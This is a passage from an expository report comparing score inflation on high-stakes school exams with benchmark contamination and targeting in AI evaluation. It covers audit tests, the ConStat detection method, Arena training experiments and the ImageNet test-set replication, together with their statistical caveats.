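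Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how these findings seemed to contradict another RAND report, in which a different team had praised Texas's gains on NAEP. Klein and colleagues replied that the two studies used different data to answer different questions. The other team had found that Texas had higher NAEP scores than other states after controlling for student demographics. A state can do well on the audit test while its official exam exaggerates its progress.

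Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the students took TAAS in 1997. TAAS mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on an open-ended mathematics test among individual students, but only 0.02 among school averages. Averaging over a school normally strengthens such a correlation because individual students' luck cancels out, as it did for the three other tests, which had school-level correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. Schools with more low-income students had lower averages on all three, as is usual, but this pattern was nearly absent on TAAS. This would happen if schools with many poor students had prepared hardest for TAAS. Twenty schools from one part of the state cannot establish that, and Klein and colleagues declined to generalize from them.

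*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) summarizes two later studies that measured the average gap across several states. Andrew Ho compared 26 states and found that scores rose 0.08 standard deviations more on state exams than on NAEP from 2003 to 2005. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found an average gap of the same size for two-year periods in four states in the 1990s, including states with quite different testing systems. The reading excess in Texas works out to 0.09 to 0.17 standard deviations per two years, somewhat above this average. *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends* (Thiessen, Magda and Ho, 2008) proposes a way to compare such trends that does not depend on the choice of passing score or scale.

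### Which questions improved

These comparisons don't show why the official score rose faster. To find out, Jacob examined individual test questions, first in Chicago and then in Texas.

Chicago began to hold back third-, sixth- and eighth-graders who scored below a minimum on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills (ITBS), a commercial multiple-choice exam. It also put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students met national norms in reading. Jacob used earlier trends and student characteristics to predict what students would have scored without the policy. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.2 in reading, while scores in other Midwestern cities stayed roughly flat. The policy evidently raised ITBS scores.

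Chicago students also took a state exam, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program (IGAP), which mattered much less to schools once the penalties depended on the ITBS. Whether the ITBS gains carried over to the IGAP depends on the comparison. Chicago improved about equally on both exams between the start and the end of the 1990s, which suggests real learning. But the IGAP improvement had mostly begun before the policy and did not speed up afterwards, while ITBS scores turned upward when the policy arrived, which suggests score inflation on the ITBS.

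Jacob accepted neither conclusion, because the exams differed too much. The ITBS put more weight on computation, while the IGAP often placed computation inside a word problem and included questions with several correct answers. Scores on the two exams had also followed different trends before the policy. An analyst could in principle reweight one exam's results to match the other's mix of questions, but this requires results for individual questions on both exams, and none were available for the IGAP.

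After the policy began, the share of correct answers on the ITBS rose by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but only 4.3 on problem-solving. In reading, all types of question improved by about 5 points. The ITBS gave considerable weight to number concepts and computation, so teachers may have concentrated on them. In the weighted-sum framework, such a gain would be smaller on the IGAP even if every student had learned more arithmetic.

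Jacob also tested whether scores had risen because students had begun to guess. The ITBS did not penalize wrong answers, and the share of eighth-graders who finished the mathematics section rose from 58% in 1994 to nearly 63% in 1998. If the extra answers had been guesses, the share of correct answers among those given would have stayed the same or fallen. The share of correct answers rose instead, and Jacob concluded that guessing explained only a small part of the gains.

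Koretz had written that a gain is of no interest unless it shows greater mastery of the whole subject. Jacob objected that a child who learns to add fractions has learned something important, even if the gain doesn't appear on another exam. This is a better defense of what Chicago's schools did than of the published scores, which most readers would take as evidence about mathematics in general.

In Texas, Jacob had question-level results for both exams, which he had lacked in Chicago. Several conspicuous differences between the exams, such as NAEP's open-response questions and its use of calculators and rulers, did not explain the faster gains on TAAS overall. Differences in skill and format explained the excess gains in fourth grade but not the trends in eighth grade. The fourth-grade gap is therefore consistent with real improvement in what TAAS emphasized. The eighth-grade gap must have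 another source, possibly coaching too specific for the skill categories to capture, cheating, or greater effort on the exam that counted. Question-level scores alone don't easily separate these explanations.

### Students who do not try

The most common objection to audit tests is that students may not try hard on a test without consequences, in which case the audit understates what they know and makes the official score look inflated. Klein and colleagues answer that low effort on NAEP should be fairly constant over time, so it drops out of a comparison of gains.

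That reply doesn't apply to a study that compares two scores from the same year, as the 1991 study partly did. Koretz and colleagues included the parallel form mainly for this reason. Students took that form for outside researchers, with nothing at stake, and did as well as on the official exam. Lack of effort is therefore a poor explanation for a gap of six or seven months, at least for those third-graders.

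Effort can also change when the stakes do. Jacob makes a version of this argument in Education Next that is harder to answer. Chicago's students undoubtedly tried harder on the ITBS after 1996. On the IGAP, they may have tried harder because of the new attention to testing, or less hard because the result no longer mattered. If effort rose on one exam and fell on the other, score gains would differ even if the exams were identical and everything students learned carried over. Part of this objection also applies to the Texas study, since steady effort on NAEP doesn't rule out rising effort on TAAS. None of these studies measured effort directly over time.

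Phelps accepts that test scores were inflated in the 1980s but denies that high stakes were the cause. He points out that all but one of the tests in Cannell's reports had no legal consequences for students, teachers or schools. Researchers had called them high-stakes because newspapers published the results. In his analysis of Cannell's data, inflation was greater in states with traditionally low scores, whether or not they had a high-stakes exam. He blames lax security for the inflation. He dismisses the 1991 study as a single experiment in an unidentified district with unidentified tests.

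Phelps's account shows that a low-stakes test is not a reliable audit if schools keep the question papers and administer the test themselves. NAEP is better protected because outsiders choose the schools and trained staff, not the classroom teachers, run the sessions. On TAAS, teachers tested their own students, so loose administration may have contributed to the Texas gap along with teaching to the test. But his argument concerns the cause of score inflation and does not undermine the comparison that reveals it. His examples show that publicity alone can lead people to raise a score, and AI leaderboards also work mostly through publicity.

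### How large a gap has to be

Koretz and Hamilton concluded that comparing trends is useful only when the disparity is very large, because even meaningful gains carry over only partly to another test. Nonpartisan Education Review is more critical of a study that compared a later Texas exam, the TAKS, with the commercial Stanford test. The study relied on an earlier match of the tests' content, done for a different grade and the older TAAS exam, in which standards common to both tests accounted for only 61% of the questions.

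In a 2026 analysis, Reardon and colleagues compared changes on state exams with changes on NAEP over two-year periods from 2009 to 2024. They covered reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8, and left out any state that had changed its exam in between. Across 628 pairs, state scores rose while NAEP scores stayed nearly flat, and the average gap was 0.051 standard deviations per two years. The gap was similar in both subjects and both grades. It did not appear between 2019 and 2022, when scores fell sharply during the pandemic and state scores fell slightly more than NAEP scores. The researchers describe the gap without calling it inflation, because state exams may also follow what the state's schools teach more closely than NAEP does.

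An average gap of this size is hard to detect in a single state. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 students per state, grade and subject, and sampling error alone shifts a two-year change by about 0.047 standard deviations. State exams test nearly everyone, but each year's exam has new questions, and the state uses a limited set of repeated questions to put the two years on one scale. If those repeated questions are unrepresentative, the state's measured trend shifts.

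States rarely report the size of this error, so Reardon and colleagues inferred it. Within one state and subject, changes on the state exam differed between grades far more than expected from NAEP, and the researchers attributed the excess to the scaling. Correcting for this lowered the estimated reliability of state trends, meaning the share of their variation that reflects true differences in progress, from almost perfect to between 0.49 and 0.61. The figure for NAEP was 0.45.

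Their estimates for the years since 2015 imply that the observed gap in one state, subject and grade typically varies by about 0.09 standard deviations around the average of 0.05. A state would need a gap of more than 0.2 within two years to stand out clearly from the others. Even then, the gap would show only that the state is unusual. Nearly all states had accountability exams in these years, so some of the ordinary variation may be inflation, just as widespread targeting can contaminate reference models.

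The state exams are still informative, because states that really improve on one kind of test tend to improve on the other. The true trends on the two have an estimated correlation of 0.74 to 0.83. Analysts can therefore use state exam gains to estimate the true change on NAEP if they discount those gains heavily. In the data since 2015, a state exam gain 0.10 standard deviations above average predicts a NAEP gain only about 0.026 standard deviations above average.

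| Estimate of the true NAEP change | Typical error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| State exam's change, taken at face value | 0.087 |
| State exam's change, minus the average gap | 0.074 |
| NAEP's own observed change | 0.047 |
| State exam's change, discounted | 0.033 |
| Both tests combined | 0.027 |

The discounted state result comes closer to the true change than NAEP's own observed change does, because it contains much less sampling error. Combining the two comes closest. When reardon and colleagues predicted NAEP results for periods they had left out of the calculation, the method worked well for 2022–24 but somewhat worse than NAEP itself for 2015–17 and 2017–19. The right discount may therefore differ between periods, and estimating it requires data in which many states took both tests.

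### Audit questions inside the exam

In 2010, Koretz and Beguin proposed self-monitoring assessments, in which the official test includes some audit items. These measure the same skill as the ordinary questions but avoid the predictable features that coaching can exploit. Suppose an exam always asks for the area of a rectangle with two sides labelled. A coached student can learn to multiply the two numbers. An audit item might instead label one side and give the perimeter. Students who understand area should be able to solve it, although it takes an extra step, while students who only learned to multiply the two numbers will get it wrong.

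Putting audit questions in the exam itself removes two problems with separate audit tests. Students answer both kinds of question in the same sitting, under the same rules and with the same reason to try. Results also arrive every year for every school, whereas NAEP tests only some years and grades and reports no school scores. Similarly, a model can answer an AI benchmark's withheld questions under the same conditions as its public ones.

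Audit items may simply be harder than ordinary ones, as in the rectangle example, so a score difference is more useful as evidence of inflation if it is larger for students whose schools had more reason to coach them. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials, on mathematics tests in three grades, which examined whether audit items could detect inflation that earlier research had documented. In many of the trials, the items worked as expected. The difference between ordinary and audit items was related to school poverty and to whether a student had scored just below the proficiency line the year before. Schools that want a higher proficiency rate gain most by moving those students over the line.

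The study calls its design severely biased toward finding too little score inflation, which makes the positive results more convincing. But some comparisons found no effect, and these are hard to interpret because coaching may have helped on the audit items too, as it seems to have done on the parallel form in 1991. The study calls for more research on how to write audit items.

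## Experiments that train models toward a benchmark on purpose

Researchers could not verify the conclusions of the school studies, because nobody knew how much coaching each school had done. AI researchers can test the method by deliberately training a model toward one test, then seeing whether a comparison with a second test reveals that training.

### Memorized questions

A model that has memorized the test is the easiest to detect. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with the test questions and solutions of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The number of copies of the test ranged from 0 to 3,162, depending on the model. With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of models trained without the test. With about 100, they jumped to the maximum.

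The researchers then tested the models on the same problems in different words, and on the same wording with different numbers. The models scored 0.04% or lower on both versions, however many copies they had seen. Comparing scores on the original test and either new version would have shown that these models' gains were specific to the original.

Real cases will be less clear. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and could do essentially no mathematics, so its whole score came from memory. A large commercial model can solve many of the problems without memorization, which adds only the ones it would have missed. Copies of the test also made up a large share of the training data, with 100 copies accounting for about 2% of the roughly 7 billion tokens (words or parts of words) that the largest model trained on. The effect of the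 copies weakened when Schaeffer and colleagues continued training on fresh text.

The experiment also compared models' scores at different temperatures, which requires no new questions. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its next word. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can ruin a memorized solution.

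### How ConStat works

Most targeting is less crude than this, and an analyst then has to decide how large a gap is too large. Dekoninck and colleagues designed ConStat for that decision. It needs only scores. By their definition, a model is contaminated if its score on a benchmark is higher than its result on a reference test predicts, by more than a chosen margin δ:

observed score − H(score on the reference test) > δ

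H is the curve that turns a reference score into a prediction. In their main tests, the researchers set δ to zero.

The analyst first chooses a reference test, which determines what kinds of gain the comparison can reveal:

- **Rephrased questions** have the same content in different words. A model that does worse on them has learned the exact text.
- **Synthetic questions** are new questions that a language model writes after seeing examples from the benchmark. A model that does worse on them has learned the particular questions, perhaps well enough to recognize them in other words.
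- **A different benchmark for the same task** has its own authors and often its own format. For GSM8K, the collection of school word problems, the researchers used MathQA, which is multiple-choice.

Dekoninck and colleagues next ran 20 reference models from well-known developers on both tests and added a random guesser. They ranked the scores on each test separately and paired scores of the same rank, so that the best score on one test went with the best on the other. H is a smooth curve through these pairs. It converts a reference score into the benchmark score with the same standing among the reference models.

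The two scores in a pair may therefore come from different models. Pairing each model's score on one test with its own score on the other makes the curve too flat, because of luck in the individual scores. That method gave misleading results in the researchers' simulations.

In one example, a model scores 60% on the reference test. The curve gives 37% as the equivalent score on the benchmark, which means that the reference test is much easier. The model scores 72% on the benchmark, so its excess is 35 points. Subtracting one score from the other would have given a gap of only 12 points.

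The last step is a bootstrap. The analyst randomly resamples the questions in each test and the reference models, both with replacement, then refits the curve and recalculates the excess. Over many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the excess depends on the particular questions and reference models used. In the example, the p-value is 0.01%, so an excess that large would be very unlikely if the model had no real excess.

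### How often ConStat was right

To validate the method, the researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, on half of the questions in each of four benchmarks. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data.) The difference in performance between the two halves showed the true effect of this training. The researchers varied the length and intensity of training, and sometimes used rephrased questions instead of the originals. They discarded 9 of the 70 models because their training had ended badly, which left 46 trained on the original questions and 15 trained on rephrased ones.

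With rephrased questions as the reference test, ConStat detected 89% of the 46 models. With synthetic questions, it detected 98% of all 61. The best rival methods, which look for signs that a model has seen particular text, reached 85% and 71%. These figures overstate how well those methods would work for an outsider, because the researchers tuned them on questions known to be clean, which an outsider would not have. The one rival method that did not need such tuning detected 22% and 16%.

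The table shows some of the models that trained on GSM8K. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model and training | True effect | Excess over rephrased test | Excess over synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original questions | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2, rephrased questions | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama 2, original questions, one pass, mixed with other data | 50.7 | 32.4 | 57.0 |
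| Phi-2, rephrased questions, one pass, mixed with other data | 6.3 | −2.7 | 6.9 |
| Phi-2, original questions, low intensity | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

In the second row, the reference test was too close to the training data. The model gained 50 points from practising on rephrased questions, and a reference test made of rephrased questions showed no excess. The parallel form in the 1991 school study probably failed for a similar reason. ConStat missed the model in the last row with both reference tests.

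Across all four benchmarks, the estimated effects followed the true ones closely. On GSM8K, however, 17 of the 18 estimates made with synthetic questions were too high, and the 18 averaged 3.6 points too high. Training on half of a benchmark may also slightly improve scores on the other half, which would make the measured "true" effect too small. Alternatively, the two models may have had a small excess on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Either way, an estimated excess of three or four points on this benchmark is weak evidence.

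A more serious limitation is that all 61 models had trained on the benchmark, so the trial measured how often ConStat detects a targeted model but could not measure how often it flags an untargeted one. The researchers examined false alarms only in simulations, where the untargeted model was equally good at both tests. Real models differ in what they are good at, and the ranking step hides how much. Suppose 20 reference models had the same range of scores on two tests, but their scores on one were unrelated to their scores on the other. Ranking would still produce a smooth curve, and many untargeted models would lie far above it.

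ConStat's false alarm rate strongly affects how often its flags are correct. Suppose 10 of 100 released models were trained toward a benchmark and ConStat flags nearly all of them. If it also flags 5% of the other 90, about two-thirds of the flagged models were trained toward the benchmark. If it flags 20% of the other 90, only about a third were.

### What ConStat found in released models

Dekoninck and colleagues also applied ConStat to models that developers had released by early 2024. No reference model did significantly worse on rephrased questions, so none seemed to depend on exact wording. With synthetic questions, several had an excess:

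- Mistral 7B scored 39% on GSM8K, about 8 points above the prediction.
- Llama 3 70B was 6.6 points above the prediction on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.
- Llama 2 70B was 3.4 points above it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.
- Yi-34B, which was not one of the reference models, was 5 points above it on ARC-Challenge and 6.5 on HellaSwag.

Meta had noted contamination of Llama 2 on HellaSwag, which gives that result some independent support. The other results have no such support, and their effects are small compared with most of those in the validation. Only 4 of the 18 models that trained on GSM8K had a true effect below 10 points, and the one model that ConStat missed was among those 4.

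The three leading 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, each had an excess of more than 7 points on GSM8K. The researchers suspect that selection caused this, rather than training on the test. The leaderboard ranked thousands of models, and many developers had merged existing models and chosen the settings by benchmark score. ConStat cannot distinguish this best-of-many effect from memorization.

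The largest gaps appeared when the reference test was a different benchmark. On GSM8K, Phi-2 scored 36 points above its prediction, and a small StableLM model scored 52%, which was 49 points above its prediction. The researchers doubt that this shows anything improper. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA in their setup required an immediate answer, so a small model trained to reason step by step would do far better on GSM8K for that reason alone. They call this the least severe kind of contamination and advise a "more nuanced interpretation" in light of the differences between the two benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also notes that ConStat requires a defensible reference test and that its evidence is statistical rather than causal.

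### Training on Arena conversations

On Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, users write questions and vote between two answers to each. There is no fixed test to memorize, but a developer can train on the kind of question that users ask. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They also found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

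The researchers fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. They drew 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data from Arena conversations and the rest from a general collection of instructions, mathematics and code. The training was otherwise identical. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. A stronger model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was better than that of Llama 3.1 8B. The untargeted measure was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

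| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than tripled the odds of winning, while MMLU scores fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific and do not translate into broader ability. They consider the gain a conservative estimate because they trained only three versions and tuned none of them. They disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

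The experiment clearly shows that training on Arena data raises Arena-style scores. It gives weaker evidence that the gain is specific to the benchmark, because the comparison test, MMLU, measures knowledge rather than conversation. A model that gets better at answering people's questions helpfully need not know more anatomy or law, so a real improvement in conversation would produce the same pattern. A chat test with questions from other users and another judge would have been a better comparison.

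Training for Arena-style contests can also raise other scores. *Arena Learning* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated Arena battles. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, another test in which a model judges the answers, rose from 8.2% to 34.2%, and its average on four standard tests, including MMLU, rose from 57.75 to 68.08. The starting model or the other training data may explain the difference between the two experiments as much as the Arena data does.

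### Preparing every model for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the term "training on the test task" for any method that brings knowledge of a test into training, such as adding exercises in its format. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They propose giving every model the same preparation before ranking them, instead of trying to detect such training.

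One study compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the average difference shrank to half a point on both tests.

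To test whether the method could remove an advantage they had created themselves, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took only the older models and gave some of them one round of practice. The practised models led the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the lead of the newer models. When the researchers applied the adjustment by giving both groups further practice, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test. The conditions were favourable, however, because the same data were used to create the advantage and to remove it.

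A second experiment showed that the newer models had learned to handle MMLU's format, in which the model sees four options together and picks the right one. The standard versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag at the time presented each option separately, and the software checked which one the model considered the most likely continuation of the question. On these versions, the newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers rewrote both tests in MMLU's format, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. When they removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead there almost vanished.

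Both formats used the same questions, so memorization of the questions can't easily explain the pattern. The newer models were better at multiple choice but did not necessarily know more. This comparison resembles school audits that change a question's format but keep its content, and it is more precise than most of them because only the format differs.

There is no equivalent experiment for GSM8K. Practice on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics along with the test's style. If the newer models had learned more mathematics in their original training, giving the older ones the same skill would also close the gap. The adjustment therefore shows that practice could account for the newer models' lead, but not whether that lead reflected greater mathematical skill.

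Fine-tuning models before ranking them also changes what the ranking measures. A customer who plans to fine-tune a model may well want its score after fine-tuning, but someone who will use it as released wants the score from before. Outsiders can apply the method only to models they can fine-tune, and these experiments covered models with public weights.

### Reinforcement learning on look-alike tasks

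In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a higher reward. Experiments in 2026 produced conflicting results on how far the gains from benchmark-like tasks carry over.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) report broad gains in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 new tasks written by experts, 1,000 in the format of SWE-bench and 700 in the format of Terminal-Bench. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the model's work passed, or zero if the work broke an existing feature. The researchers decided in advance which version would be final and tuned no settings on any benchmark, which rules out the best-of-many effect. They tested the model on six benchmarks, four of which came out after they had collected the training tasks.

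| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Released after the training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | No | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | No | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Yes | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Yes | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | Yes | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Yes | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The gains on the newer benchmarks can't come from leaked questions. Together, they are also larger than chance would easily produce. The individual figures are uncertain, though, because Mehta and colleagues ran each test once, and the rise on SWE-Marathon is from one solved task to five. All three researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks of this kind.

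The researchers attribute the transfer to a change in the model's working habits. Before training, its failed attempts at DeepSWE tasks typically passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In the cases the researchers read, the trained model followed every requirement and checked its work more thoroughly. They chose these cases from tasks the model had newly solved, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

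An analyst could easily draw the wrong conclusion from these results by treating Terminal-Bench 2.1 as the targeted measure and SWE-Bench Pro as the untargeted one. The gain in log-odds is 0.79 on the first and 0.20 on the second, and the excess of 0.59 is almost as large as model B's in the worked example. Yet the training included more tasks in the SWE-bench format than in the Terminal-Bench format. Chance could explain much of the difference, since Terminal-Bench 2.1 has only 89 tasks and its starting score comes from another organization's runs.

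*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. Fine-tuning on SWE-bench-style work usually improved performance on the kind of task used in training, but it did not consistently improve performance on other kinds of programming, including LiveCodeBench, a test built from programming-contest problems. These results are compatible with those of Mehta and colleagues, whose six benchmarks all involve an agent completing a software or command-line task over many steps. A habit of careful checking would help on all six, but it would help less with a short contest problem.

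Scores on distant tests can also fall for reasons unrelated to whether the targeted gain is real. Raj, Maan and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model for English and eight Indian languages in four reinforcement-learning environments. Its score rose by 36 points on MATH but fell by 19 on XQuAD-Indic, which tests reading comprehension in Indian languages. The share of answers in English had risen from 9% to 92%, and the model gained almost 12 points on the English version of the same test, so it had evidently not lost its reading ability. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that gains in mathematics came with improvement on some other tasks and forgetting on others.

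### Aiming at one benchmark or at many

Most of these experiments train a model toward one test or one kind of task, often using a small model and a large amount of targeted training. A large developer may use many mild methods at once and aim at dozens of benchmarks. The resulting gains are probably harder to detect, partly because more of them are real.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes experiments that selected pretraining text to suit each of ten benchmarks in turn. Each selection produced the best or tied-best score on its target benchmark. Scores on related tests often rose too. Targeting ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, also raised scores on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Targeting WinoGrande, a common-sense test, raised scores on another language test but lowered them on MMLU. Comparing WinoGrande with MMLU would therefore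 have revealed the targeting, but comparing ARC-Easy with ARC-Challenge might have missed it.

When the researchers targeted all ten benchmarks together, the model ranked between first and fourth on every one, and the trade-offs disappeared. They also targeted a varied group of other benchmarks and held out the ten as a check. The average score on the ten rose from 56.0 without targeting to 60.9, and after an initial plateau it kept rising as they added more benchmarks to the targeted group. If a developer did this, comparing targeted with untargeted scores would reveal only a small part of the effort, because much of the gain carries over to the untargeted benchmarks.

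## Test sets rebuilt to match the original

Researchers rebuild a benchmark to avoid a weakness of the Arena experiment, whose two tests measured different abilities. They repeat the procedure that produced the original questions, run existing models on the new questions and measure the drop in score. The models finished training before the new questions existed, so they can't have memorized them. If the two sets match in content and difficulty, any drop beyond chance comes from optimization for the original set.

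That condition is hard to meet. The best-known attempts date from 2019 to 2024, and the models they tested are now obsolete. But they showed how matching goes wrong and started a debate about how to interpret a drop in scores on the rebuilt test set.

### New images for two old benchmarks

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs, and a model has to name what each one shows. By 2019 researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, often adjusting their models' settings on the same images they used for their published scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

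The researchers took new images from the original sources, a larger collection called Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet. They used only Flickr photographs from about the same years as the originals, because objects such as cars and mobile phones had changed since. For ImageNet, they gave the original instructions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team did the work of the original student labellers. The new sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

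The researchers then tested models from a decade of research. The table shows six of them, with the drops also converted to log-odds.

| Benchmark and model | Original score | New score | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1.06 | 1 and 1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.86 | 27 and 27 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.78 | 31 and 31 |
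| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.62 | 1 and 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.58 | 21 and 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.50 | 64 and 64 |

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. Chance can't explain it, since accuracy measured on 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point.

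Two explanations for the drop remained. Researchers might have fitted their models to the particular images in the original test through years of tuning, which is called adaptive overfitting, or the new images might differ systematically from the old ones. A single model's drop combines both effects, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning, so adaptive overfitting should have made their scores drop more. Instead, each extra point on the original test came with 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the models and that overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop.

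However, the comparison of early and late models depends on the scale. In log-odds, the best model in the table lost more than the weakest one on both benchmarks, so later models' smaller drops in percentage points are partly a ceiling effect. The larger log-odds losses could mean that tuning did contribute to the later models' drops, or equally that the new images vary more in difficulty, which would make the new test's slope flatter. The order of the models is the same on either scale, so it is better evidence than the size of the drops.

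### How matching made the new images harder

Recht and colleagues had tried to control difficulty through selection frequency, the share of Mechanical Turk workers who picked a photograph as an example of its label. Workers rarely disagree about a clear picture of a throne but often disagree about a cluttered one. The researchers made three versions of the new ImageNet set, all with correct labels:

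- In the main version, they matched selection frequencies to those of the original. Scores fell by 11.8 points on average.
- In another, they took only images that at least 70% of workers had selected. Scores fell by 3.2 points.
- In the last, they took the ten most frequently selected images for each label. Scores rose by 2.1 points.

The accuracy gap between the highest and lowest versions was about as large as the range among all the post-AlexNet neural networks tested. A small error in matching could therefore cause a large drop in accuracy.

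Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found such an error in the main version. Recht's team estimated each image's selection frequency, usually from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. The noise was equally likely to raise or lower any one image's estimate, but matching the test sets on these estimates introduced a bias.

As a simplified example, suppose there are only two kinds of photograph, clear ones that 90% of workers would select and doubtful ones that 60% would select. Nine in ten photographs on Flickr are doubtful, while nine in ten in ImageNet are clear because its makers had already removed images that few workers selected. The researchers ask ten workers about each photograph and match images that got exactly eight votes. A clear photograph gets eight votes 19% of the time, and a doubtful one 12% of the time.

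Flickr photographs with eight votes are much harder than ImageNet photographs with eight votes. About 94% of the ImageNet group are clear, and the group's true selection frequency averages 88%. Only 15% of the Flickr group are clear, because doubtful photographs are so common among the Flickr images that many get eight votes by luck. The Flickr group's true selection frequency averages 65%.

Checking the votes again doesn't reveal the problem. Recht's team found an average selection frequency of 73% for the new set and 71% for the original, which looked like a good match, but they had used the same votes to choose the new images. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping a large pile of fair coins ten times each. A few will land heads every time, and only new flips can distinguish them from two-headed coins.

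They therefore collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set, which had appeared to lead by two points, actually trailed by more than four. Both averages are higher than in the first study, probably because the team screened its workers more strictly. The bias also appeared in the first study's own data. When the team repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, which adds noise, the drop in scores grew from 12 points to 14.

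Next they estimated how models would have scored on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Reweighting the images by the 40 new votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies estimated from 40 votes are still noisy, and a standard correction for that noise reduced the drop to 4.6. A fuller statistical model gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, so about eight of the 11.7 points came from how the researchers chose the images.

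The correction also removed the clear evidence that later models had improved more on the new images, which had counted in the benchmark's favour. Each extra point on the original test now came with about 1.01 points on the new one, with a margin of 0.09.

The remaining 3.6 points are an approximate upper limit on the average model's loss from overfitting, since they also include the effects of every other mismatch between the two sets. For example, workers had approved the original images twice, in the original project and again in the rebuild, but had approved the new images only once.

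### Public and private halves of one test

Researchers don't need to match a new test set to the original if someone has split a single test at random. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, does this routinely. Contestants receive the test examples without the answers and submit predictions for all of them. During the competition, the site shows them their scores on one part, the public split. Their scores on the rest, the private split, decide the winner after the deadline. If the split is random, the two parts differ only by chance, so a higher score on the public split than on the private one is a sign of overfitting.

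Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions that used simple accuracy, the average difference was usually within two points and fell about equally often in either direction. Five competitions had larger gaps, each with a likely cause other than overfitting. One did not split its data randomly, one used recordings from only seven people, and three had a public or private split of about 200 examples or fewer.

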